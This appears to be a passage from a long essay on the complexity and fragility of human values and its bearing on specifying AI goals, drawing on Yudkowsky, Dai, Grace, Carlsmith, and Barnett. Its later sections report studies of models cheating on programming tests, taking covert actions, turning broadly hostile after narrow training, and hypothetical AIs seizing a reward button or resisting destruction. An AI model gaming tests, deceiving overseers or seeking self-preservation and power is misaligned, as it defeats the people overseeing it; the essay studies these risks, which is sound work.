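The results for the pills are harder to interpret. Some people who refuse the machine may object to its tanks and electrodes, which a pill doesn't involve. But people may also expect to go on seeing their family and doing their job after taking a pill, so they may think they are giving up less of their real life. The high figure for the functioning pill shows that most participants didn't object to pills as such. Many seem to want to do things well and not only to feel good, although functioning better could also be a means to feeling good later.

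The surveys are therefore evidence that many people have both a status quo bias and more than one end. They don't show how many ends people have, because someone who cares only about pleasure and reality could give every answer in the table.

Calling the preference for a familiar life a "bias" also assigns it to the planner. Someone who stays in the machine may be loyal to the friends they remember, and may want to keep this particular life for its own sake, as a parent wants to keep their own child rather than exchange it for a more delightful one. The percentages would be the same whether the reluctance is an error or a value, so counting it as either requires a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

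### What a decisive test would need

To test whether people value real friendship for its own sake, researchers would need two lives that felt exactly the same and differed only in whether the friends were real. Half of the participants would have to start in each life, so that staying put favored reality as often as illusion. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points when the percentages are near 50, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, many times more than De Brigard had.

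They would also have to check that participants believed the story, and exclude or question those who kept worrying about breakdowns. They could then explain how a concern for real friends might have developed because it was useful, give people time to think, and ask again. People who then wanted to be rid of the concern would be treating it as a habit, while those who wanted to keep it, even accepting that it would never make anyone happier, would be treating it as an end. Repeating the study with knowledge, freedom and the rest of Frankena's list would give some idea of how many ends there are.

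No existing survey comes close to showing whether people's ultimate values are complicated. Even in a study that did, the researchers would have to decide in advance to count what people endorse after reflection as their values. Ana the minimizer, who wants the opposite of everything she chooses, would fill in the questionnaire exactly as Ana the maximizer, who wants what she chooses, would.

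## What is lost when part of a complex value is left out

Even a very good survey of people's ultimate values would probably miss a few, so anyone who acted on it would be using an incomplete list. How much this matters depends on what the missing values contribute to the others. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Wei Dai questions the common assumptions that complicated values need a complicated world to satisfy them and that only a complete description of the values will bring that world about.

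### An alien with one dominant wish

Dai imagined an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, an imaginary material that experiences only pleasure. This matters to the alien orders of magnitude more than anything else. While he has no way of doing it, he lives much as a human would. If he passed his values on to a machine powerful enough to act on them, the machine would fill the universe with orgasmium.

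The alien's values take at least as long to describe as a human being's, but they lead to a future with almost no variety. Complex values therefore need not produce a complex outcome, at least when we judge outcomes by the variety of lives in them. The alien would also get nearly everything he wants from a very short instruction, "Fill the universe with orgasmium," even though it leaves out all his human values. In the same way, the diner with a thousand ranked dishes got the best one from the instruction "serve boiled rice."

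Dai suspected that human beings might resemble the alien. People have many values that do not reduce to one another, but most seem easy to satisfy. For example, a person can keep up with only so many close friends, no matter how many resources they have. If a few human values can always be satisfied further with more resources, those few would shape most of the future of a civilization that had a galaxy's resources. That future might still be complicated, since simple goals can have complicated results. An agent that cared only about those few values might then give people almost everything they want, and someone might be able to write those values down by hand.

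Dai did not claim to know whether human values are like this. He wanted people to compare the loss from leaving values out with the expected loss from mistakes in trying to capture them all. He hesitated to publish the idea because people attached to a single great moral principle could use it as an excuse.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a woman cares about friendship and scientific discovery. Each unit of resources spent on friendship adds 2 points, up to a cap of 10. Each unit spent on discovery adds 1 point, without limit. An agent spends the resources for her, and it either knows about both values or has heard only of discovery. Her total depends on whether the two scores add or multiply:

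| Resources | Added, agent knows both | Added, agent knows only discovery | Multiplied, agent knows both | Multiplied, agent knows only discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,000 | 9,950 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,005 | 1,000,000 | 9,999,950 | 0 |

If the scores add, leaving out friendship lowers her total by a third when resources are scarce, by half a percent when she has a thousand units, and by practically nothing when she has a million. If they multiply, because discoveries mean nothing to her without friends to share them with, she loses the whole total however many resources she has. Dai saw this limit to his proposal and said that a value that stops growing would still have to go into the description if it multiplied one that kept growing.

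Even when values are added together, leaving one out can lose most of the total. An agent that knew only about friendship would spend 5 of its million units, earn 10 of a possible 1,000,005 points, and have no reason to use the remaining units. To leave values out safely, someone has to know which ones keep growing with resources, and Dai was unsure of this even for his own values.

Even when values are multiplied, leaving one out doesn't always lose everything. Scientists make friends at work, so an agent that pursued only discovery might produce 1 point of friendship as a side effect. With a million units, her product would be 1,000,000, about a tenth of what she could have had. But a powerful agent might find a way to make discoveries without bringing scientists together, as in the third-alternative test, and then that friendship would disappear.

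### A single missing part

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values contain several parts whose loss, one at a time, would leave the future with almost no value. He does not claim this about every part. He gives three examples, each of a mind that has nearly the whole of human value but lacks one thing:

- Without boredom, it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
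- Without any concern for what its feelings are about, it has the feelings of making a discovery, finding a lover and helping a friend, but does none of these things.
- Without any concern for conscious experience, it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible.

The LessWrong wiki illustrates the thesis by noting that dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to their friend. Arbital similarly suggests that an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it.

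These three cases are persuasive. Consciousness, for example, seems to multiply other values, since even people who disagree about pleasure tend to see little point in a universe that nobody experiences. But the cases don't show that most parts of human value are like this, and Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that they are not. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities losing any one of which would eliminate most of the future's expected value, and adds that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these. If so, the aliens could lack many other human values and still create something worth having.

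Some critics thought that boredom wouldn't need to be specified, because any intelligent agent has to explore in order to learn. One compared animals and found that those that seem not to mind monotony, such as spiders and sea urchins, tend to have small brains and short lives, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. He expected minds competing in a changing world to keep needing to learn, and so to keep getting bored. Yudkowsky answered that an agent that values novelty only as a means will explore for as long as exploring serves its other goals, and then repeat the best thing it has found. The critic's argument holds only while competition keeps changing which actions work best, so it doesn't cover the case Yudkowsky had in mind, where one agent has no competitors left.

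### Missing parts and small errors

Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, noticed that in all examples of this kind, someone writes out a description of value and forgets something entirely. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. She thought a description that a machine learned from many examples would more likely be a little wrong in many places, like a computer-generated face, and might still be very good. She also thought that even a handwritten description could come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

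Even when values multiply, leaving out a part is much worse than making a small error in its weight. Suppose ten goods multiply together and an agent has 100 units of resources to divide among them. The best division is 10 units each, for a product of 10 billion. An agent that doesn't know about one of the goods gives it nothing, and the product is zero. Now suppose the agent knows about all ten but gives five of them 20 percent too much weight and the other five 20 percent too little. It gives 12 units to each of the overweighted goods and 8 to each of the others, for a product of about 8.2 billion, which is 18 percent below the best.

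Alex Turner, an AI researcher who reviewed Grace's essay, mentions a general limit on the harm that small errors can do. Suppose the score a description gives to any possible future is never off by more than 3 points out of 100. The best future is worth 100, so its score is at least 97. The agent picks the future with the highest score, which must also be at least 97, so that future is really worth at least 94. In general, an agent that perfectly optimizes the description loses at most twice the largest possible error.

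This result is consistent with the fragility thesis, but it shows that the thesis requires a description that is badly wrong about at least some futures. Arbital's 950-byte definition meets that requirement because it could give a universe without consciousness 100 points when the correct score is zero, even though few bytes are missing. One commenter on Grace's essay objected to the whole debate on similar grounds, saying that nobody had agreed on how to measure the distance between a description and the truth, and that two descriptions can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

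Turner's own complaint was that fragility measures sensitivity, so the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete unless it specifies which changes to a description are being considered and what process turns the description into a future. Grace's other main argument is about that process. If an agent with slightly wrong values gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that many people and companies already have aims that differ from those of humanity in general, and that laws and social pressures restrain them. She thought the result might be a wonderful future, though not the best one possible.

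### Extreme optimization

Small errors in familiar cases can become large ones in unfamiliar cases. A visitor to a town can choose restaurants fairly well by the length of the line outside, because people wait for good food. But if she looked for the longest line in the entire country, she might end up at a passport office instead of a restaurant.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, considers "extremal Goodhart" the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to stop working once people aim at them. A slightly wrong description of value may closely match true value across the futures that people ordinarily compare, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger set, where the match may break down. The future that scores highest on that description would then be no better, on average,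 than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

Carlsmith adds that the argument is not conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. The visitor's method failed at the passport office because people stand in line for many reasons. A rule that counted only lines of people holding menus would have kept working in a much wider search.

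He then shows that the argument leads to conclusions that most of its defenders don't want. Nothing in it refers to machines or aliens, so it should also apply between people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they had unlimited power. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each fill the universe with something the other considered worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person can trust only themselves, and perhaps only their present self.

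Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an agent that cared only about making paperclips. If he is right, a moderate difference in values does not always ruin the outcome, and extremal Goodhart is less general than it looks. He also thinks much of the apparent danger comes from assuming a single agent that rules everything and optimizes without restraint. People have always had different values, and they have managed partly because nobody could impose theirs on everyone else. But he doesn't think dividing power is enough, since a world shared among agents that all wanted different kinds of office supplies would still contain little that people care about.

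### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out part of what a person values must end badly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about, and more of any attribute is always better. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so after a certain point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine maximizes its objective, which nobody changes along the way.

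Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easiest to measure, so they tell the machine to maximize those two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

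| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then raises them past the best point and leaves the designers worse off than when they started. Its score rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it when the machine starts doing harm.

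In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

An omitted attribute can fall to its floor without disaster, as in the website example. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true value, however low, no attribute can rise or fall forever among the states that resources allow and that reach that level. If this holds, the machine will push the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If it fails, at least one incomplete objective does not guarantee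 such a loss. For example, if the machine can always turn one unit of well-being into exactly one unit of revenue, and the designers value the two equally, it can go on trading forever without changing the total value.

The theorem also explains why leaving out friendship lowered the total so little when the scores were added. Friendship could fall only to zero. Suppose instead that the omitted value were freedom from pain, and that each unit of pain the agent caused added 0.1 points of discovery but subtracted 1 point for the pain. A million units of pain would then add 100,000 points and subtract 1,000,000. Dai's shortcut is therefore safe only if the omitted values stop growing and cannot fall far.

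The model makes the strong assumption that increasing one attribute always leaves less room for the others. In practice, values often support one another, so a machine told only to increase engagement might still protect some of the community's well-being because unhappy people leave. The model also makes the strong assumption that the machine optimizes without end and that nobody revises its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the person update the objective can lead to better results, which is relevant to how people should give goals to AI systems.

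The proof doesn't require many attributes. It holds when L is 2 and J is 1, so a person with just two simple values can lose without limit if someone leaves one out.

### How much of the possible value an imperfect future captures

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how many of the futures humanity might reach without aiming at the best would capture most of the value it could have achieved. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. On their definition, a future has exactly half that value if guaranteeing it is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They conclude that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, though they grant that a wide range intuitively seems to qualify, since many people would prefer a guaranteed pleasant future to that coin toss.

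Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and no war, and list ways even this future might fall far short. It might mistreat digital minds, adopt a mistaken theory of well-being, or remain tiny when it could have filled galaxies. They do not say which answers to these questions are correct, but they argue that on many moral views a single wrong answer loses most of the value, and the people living in that future might never notice.

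Their simplest model multiplies several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The effect of multiplying is easiest to see beside a model that averages the same factors. With five factors, the results are:

| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the average future | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Value that one future in a thousand exceeds | 0.48 | 0.87 |
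| Share of futures with at least half of that value | About 1.5% | About 69% |

Both columns use the same factors, so the whole difference comes from the rule for combining them. The model is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many factors there are, and in a real society a good answer to one question may make good answers to others more likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine whole moral views. They call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, since humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, so a society would have to use its resources in almost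 exactly the best way to come close to the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views on which value has an upper limit are fussy too, even though a civilization could get near the limit with a fraction of its resources. Suppose x units of resources devoted to good things add x/(x + 10) points, and x units devoted to bad things subtract the same amount, so each has a limit of 1 point. A civilization with a million units that devotes one in ten thousand to bad things and the rest to good things gains almost 1 point and loses 0.91, which leaves 0.09. The upper-limit views that are easygoing set a low limit on the difference humanity can make, and apply it only after weighing good and bad together. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible for other reasons.

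This argument only partly supports the fragility thesis. Yudkowsky warned of a future with almost nothing of worth, but a future with 5 percent of the possible value may still be wonderful for everyone in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about common-sense utopia. Grace could therefore be right to predict a wonderful but imperfect future, even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that most of the possible value would be lost.

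### Complexity without fragility, and fragility without complexity

Defenders of complex values usually present complexity and fragility together, and Arbital combines them in a single argument. But a value can be long or short to describe, and it can be tolerant or intolerant of omissions, in any combination:

| | Tolerates a missing part | Does not tolerate a missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | One coin from each year from 1900 to 1999, each counting equally | Friendship multiplied by discovery |
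| Long description | Ten thousand pieces of music, with their values added | Worthwhile happiness, if Yudkowsky is right about it |

The telephone number in the wiki's analogy is short, since ten digits take only about 33 bits, but one wrong digit is enough to reach a stranger. Hedonism may also be short, yet by Carlsmith's argument a hedonist could lose nearly everything if the idea of pleasure were slightly different. By contrast, the coin collector who misses one year loses only 1 percent of what she wants.

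Suppose someone who loves ten thousand pieces of music loses the recordings of 500 of them, chosen at random. She keeps about 95 percent of what she valued if she values each piece separately, but nothing if she values them only as a complete collection. Describing her values takes an equally long list of music in either case, and the two descriptions differ only in a single sentence about how the pieces combine.

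## What complexity of value implies for giving AI systems goals

Leaving one line out of a description of someone's values does the most damage when a powerful machine acts on the rest. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't understand English, so the user holds up a photo of the mother, lets the device match it to her body, and sets the goal as her distance from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the center.

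### Patching the wish

If the user adds that the building must not explode, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The user could also forbid outcomes in which the walls crumble or rescue workers carry out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky says the wish would grow into a giant lookup table of the user's judgments about every path events could take.

This list is long because each patch forbids just one of the many ways to leave a building. A rescuer who wanted the mother alive and unhurt, and who knew what explosions and falls do to people, would reject all of these routes without a list. Yudkowsky notes that nobody's brain contains a ready-made sentence against blowing up a building with their mother inside. People foresee that she would die, and they don't want that. The number of patches therefore doesn't show that the user has complicated ends, just as complicated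 conduct doesn't show it.

Yudkowsky's evidence for complicated ends comes from questions about outcomes. The user would rather have their mother unburned than burned, and led out by a firefighter than seized by a giant purple monster. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would prefer the dog to live. They might hesitate if saving her meant the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. The goal "alive and unhurt" does not settle these questions. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, because nobody can predict which values the device's route will affect.

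That conclusion is too strong for most rescues, since a firefighter who has never heard of Bach can still carry the mother out. It is more plausible for a device that searches through every physically possible route, and how hard the device searches matters a great deal. One reader objected that firefighters rescue people far more often than explosions throw them clear. The Pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by the chance that it will not reset time after that outcome. Suppose that a rescue to a distance of 30 meters has a 1 in 10 chance, and an explosion that throws her 300 meters has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the chance of no reset is proportional to distance, it is ten times as high for the explosion, and the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely overall. If that chance instead grows tenfold with every 30 meters, it is a billion times as high for the explosion, which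 becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue even though the user has left out the same values in both cases.

### The cheeseburger

In Wei Dai's 2011 discussion of reflective equilibrium, a commenter wanted a machine that would bring him a cheeseburger without burning up the world or killing the neighbor's dog for meat. He asked Dai whether the machine would need a lot of specific knowledge about people, and if so, how solving the world's problems would be any different.

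Dai was not convinced that it would. He suggested a utility function that assigns negative value to anything consequential that crosses a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. He added that failing to think of a simple goal for a task is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because an enormous number of goals are short enough to write by hand.

The commenter asked about knowledge, but knowledge alone would not save the dog. A machine that wants only a cheeseburger could know exactly how much the neighbor loves the dog, and use this only to avoid getting caught. Dai's boundary does more:

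| What could go wrong | Wants only a cheeseburger and knows all about people | The same machine with a boundary around the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| It kills the neighbor's dog for meat | Possible | Ruled out, because the dog is outside |
| It turns the town into a cattle farm | Possible | Ruled out |
| It scalds someone in the kitchen | Possible | Possible |
| It delivers a poisoned cheeseburger | Possible | Possible, unless "cheeseburger" means a safe one |

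If the machine is barred from having consequential effects outside the kitchen, this one short restriction makes it leave the whole town alone without valuing anything in it. But "consequential" is hard to define. Every working kitchen gives off heat and smells, so the restriction has to allow small effects. A fixed physical threshold would be short to state, but a virus could escape without exceeding it. If "consequential" means "whatever people would mind", the restriction depends on the human values it was supposed to replace.

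A machine that fetches a cheeseburger fairly safely therefore needs plenty of knowledge and a carefully chosen restriction, but it does not need complex ultimate values. Dai also pointed out that what he really wants may be less complex than the information a machine needs to solve a particular problem while leaving everything else as it was. An instruction to leave everything else alone gets long if someone lists what "everything else" includes, because the world contains so many things. People who struggle to write safe instructions for a task have learned that means are hard to specify, and may conclude too quickly that their ultimate values are hard to specify too.

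In the comments on Arbital's page on complexity of value, one participant doubted that the complexity of the right goal made much practical difference. He thought that nobody is ready to commit a machine irrevocably to any goal, and that this would be true even if everyone wanted only diamonds. Another participant replied that complexity does make a difference if it affects ordinary tasks. Developers may want a machine that paints all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, or that stops when someone presses the pause button. If even these goals are hard to state, people with modest aims have the same problem as people who want to plan the whole future.

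### Barnett and Yudkowsky

By 2023, people could type a request in English and a machine would usually do what they meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) thought that this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected advanced AI to fail to understand human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to write down a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, which they called the value identification problem.

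An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or keep silent, whereas anyone can consult the ratings of a function that solves the value identification problem. Barnett argued that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, was on the way to providing such a function, because it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person and generally did what users intended. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

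Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argued that wishes have a lot of hidden complexity, which developers would have to get into an AI's preferences. The process is already unreliable, he said, and this complexity makes it harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. In May 2024 he wrote in a note added to the top of his original essay that the story was about the algorithmic complexity of human values and that its central example is not an AI.

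Barnett restated his case under that essay later in 2024. He argued that if someone has a function that a computer can use to reliably rate any state of the world, an AI only has to care about "this function", a phrase that is short however complicated the function is. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can attach a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If the ratings come from a person pressing a button, he said, an AI that experiments will find that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces high ratings. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, since judging a result is usually easier than producing it and people can use other software to help them check.

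A participant in the 2023 discussion noted that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger would know little about the situation and would be too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model built into the system could use the system's information. The reply is fair, but the example still shows that a pointer to what's good can be short and useless, either because it leads to a poor judge or because nothing makes the machine act on the answer.

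Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Arbital says that building a well-behaved AI would be hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", and language models have reduced that work considerably. Barnett is right that people described this as one of the difficulties. But, as Yudkowsky points out, referring to something complicated doesn't shorten its description, and giving a machine access to a good judge doesn't make it care about the judge's verdicts.

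### Complexity for a model that already has the concepts

One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that the conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity was the one that matters for AI. He proposed measuring how long a description of the goal has to be for a machine that already has a detailed model of the world:

K(values, given the learned model)

Suppose that describing human values from scratch takes 10 million bits, and that a machine has learned a million concepts from human writing, one of which matches human values exactly. Specifying which concept it is takes about 20 bits. If the closest concept is instead slightly wrong and correcting it takes 5,000 bits, the total is 5,020 bits, about 0.05% of the original length.

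Learning human concepts makes the right goal easier for a machine to specify. It also makes many similar, wrong goals easier to specify, such as doing what people say they approve of or what the people who grade its answers will reward. Several of these goals can fit the training data equally well. If training also favors simple goals, and each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability, then a wrong goal that takes 18 bits is four times as likely as the right goal at 20 bits.

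Another participant compared Barnett's function to a genetic score. In the comparison, a scientist wants cow cells that will grow into good meat in a vat, which requires about 500 changes to their genes. A new paper provides a program that scores how well any genome meets this goal. The scientist can now name the target in a few words, but still has no way to make the 500 changes in a cell. A critic answered that the comparison works only if developers have no idea how to use an AI's concepts to direct what it does, and that by 2024 developers had several plausible plans for doing so.

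### Two arguments from complexity to difficulty

The same participant set out two ways to argue from the complexity of values to the difficulty of giving them to an AI. One goes through the chance of getting the right values without steering:

1. People fail when they try to write down what they want, so what they want has a long description.
2. The process that produces an advanced AI gives it some set of values, with some probability for each set.
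3. Nobody knows how to steer this process toward a particular set.
4. Without steering, a set of values with a long description is very unlikely to come up.
5. So an advanced AI is unlikely to have human values.

The other argument starts from the same premise but concerns how hard it is to point at our values. The more complex they are, the harder this is, and so the more effort it takes to make an AI pursue them. Barnett's function directly answers this argument because it offers an easy way to point at something complex. It doesn't affect the argument from chance, which doesn't depend on pointing.

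The shared premise is weaker than it looks, because a wish can fail for several reasons. The person may have many ends, a single idea such as "alive" may take a long time to define from scratch, or the writer may have been in a hurry and chosen distance as the measure. Even a short description can be hard to get right, as the open questions inside utilitarianism showed.

A commenter raised a different objection to the argument from chance. If developers have no control over which values an AI ends up with, they have almost no chance of getting even very simple ones. A goal that takes 50 bits to specify is one of 2^50 strings of that length, so the odds of hitting it by luck are about 1 in 10^15. Any realistic goal will be longer than that, because even a crude one that mentions human beings has to define them. The complexity of human values therefore adds very little to the argument, since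 it only makes a negligible chance smaller.

Complexity matters more if developers have partial control, as the commenter acknowledged. Suppose that they can set some number of bits correctly and luck decides the rest:

| Length of the target | No control | 40 bits of control | 5,000 bits of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^18 | Certain |
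| 5,000 bits | 1 in 10^1505 | 1 in 10^1493 | Certain |

The target's complexity hardly matters in the first and third columns, but in the middle column a 50-bit target is very unlikely to be hit and a 100-bit target is practically impossible to hit.

Developers don't have to choose goals at random, because they can use people's judgments about which of two outcomes is better. Each such answer supplies at most one bit, so 5,000 bits require at least 5,000 answers, which is a small data set by current standards. The length of the description is then a minor obstacle, provided that the answers bear on every part of it. According to Arbital, they may not. If none of the examples depends on a particular 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition, training leaves those 50 bytes undetermined.

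One defender of MIRI's position argued that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong preferences. A system with mistaken ideas about chemistry will make bad predictions, and will probably make similar mistakes in other fields, but a system that doesn't care about human welfare can predict everything just as well as one that does. This explains how a machine could learn what people value long before it learned to value the same things. The argument doesn't depend on whether those values are simple or complex.

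### What language models know and what they do

About a year after his original post, Barnett restated his argument, saying that language models normally carry out instructions as users intend them, not in the rigidly literal way of the older stories. This is plainly true of everyday requests, and it is evidence against expecting AI systems to behave like the enchanted broom. Later experiments have tested less familiar cases.

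In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. Larger models also came closer to valuing intermediate steps according to where the steps led, as an agent with instrumental values would. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices gave different weights to human lives in different countries, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

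This appears to be a case of a model stating a principle, that people's lives matter equally, and then choosing against it. But the choices were between written descriptions, and a model that has to pick one of two options can't express indifference. The usual limits on inferring values from behavior also apply. Even consistent choices need not be simple. A ranking of 500 outcomes can be perfectly consistent but have no pattern, and describing such a ranking takes about 3,770 bits.

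In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing else about right and wrong. Afterward, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

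Training a model in one bad habit can make it behave badly in many other ways, which suggests that its good conduct isn't stored as thousands of independent parts. Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the reason in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. By comparing its internal activity during good and bad answers, they found a single direction in that activity that distinguished the two. Removing it sharply reduced the bad behavior, even in versions trained on different data. The single direction didn't explain everything, however. Their smallest version added nine small components to the original model, and six of these contributed to general misbehavior while two contributed only to bad medical advice.

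This is some of the best evidence for Barnett's short pointer. A direction in this model consists of 5,120 numbers, or roughly 80,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the whole model takes more than 200 billion bits. The evidence also counts against Arbital's expectation that good conduct, unlike truth-finding, has no simple core that carries over between kinds of cases. Relative to what the model has already learned, something like a core seems to exist. But a direction that separates a helpful assistant from a villain falls far short of a full account of human values. For example, it probably doesn't separate worthwhile happiness from pleasure produced by a wire in the brain's pleasure center.

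The experiments are less encouraging about whether a model will act on values it understands. A model that gives harmful answers this widely can presumably still tell harmful from harmless, so a fairly small amount of training changed its behavior without removing that knowledge. If a few numbers are enough to make a model behave well, a few may also be enough to make it behave badly.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tries to describe good conduct to a model that already understands the words. The document has more than 20,000 words, or at least 200,000 bits at ten bits a word. Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though the constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do. One reason it gives is that narrow rules can generalize badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even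 when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Betley's experiment produced the same kind of spread from a narrow habit to a broad character.

The constitution uses words such as "honesty" and "care" without defining them from scratch, which would have been pointless before machines learned what people mean by them. This approach relies on Barnett's point. But Anthropic guards against Yudkowsky's point by not assuming that Claude has adopted the values described. It says that its training methods are imperfect and that a version of Claude could have harmful values without knowing it, so it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

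Other tests show more directly that a model can state a rule and break it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR noted that models disavowed this sort of cheating when asked, and concluded that they had cheated despite understanding what users wanted.

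In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on an attempt to close this gap. They trained o3 to recall written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and to reason about those rules before acting. In tests meant to tempt the model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. Even so, the results suggest that developers can get a model to follow the rules it knows more consistently, though not yet with complete reliability.

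The rules in these tests are short compared with all of human morality; "Don't secretly withhold information" is only four words. If a capable model can state such a rule and still break it, the complexity of human values can't be the main reason it breaks the rule.

Yudkowsky said in the 2023 discussion that developers should not want to put a language model's picture of human morality in charge of a superintelligence anyway. He would rather give such a machine aims like accepting correction and having little impact on the world. He thought these aims were missing from the training data because humans don't have them. Another participant pointed out that people write about them, so a model can learn the concepts. Models probably can, but the tests on o3 suggest that learning such a concept is easier than acting on it consistently.

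*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use, including in situations unlike their training. But it says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to gain power over people is extremely dangerous. If this is right, a machine may not need to have all human values to be safe in ordinary work, but people would need much more confidence in its motives before giving it the chance to take control.

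### Skilled conduct and rich ends

An AI's skill may come from its knowledge and planning, as a Go player's does. So an AI that can write software, comfort a grieving user and discuss Bach need not have equally varied ends. Someone who concludes that it must is again inferring complicated values from complicated conduct.

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes three imaginary machines. One's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, another's is to fill the universe with diamond, and the third's is to keep its reward button pressed. All three would have reason to build factories, whether for computers, for diamonds or for robots to guard the button. All three would also try to survive, since a destroyed machine can't pursue its goal. Factories, defenses and an apparent love of life can therefore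 be means to very different, very simple goals.

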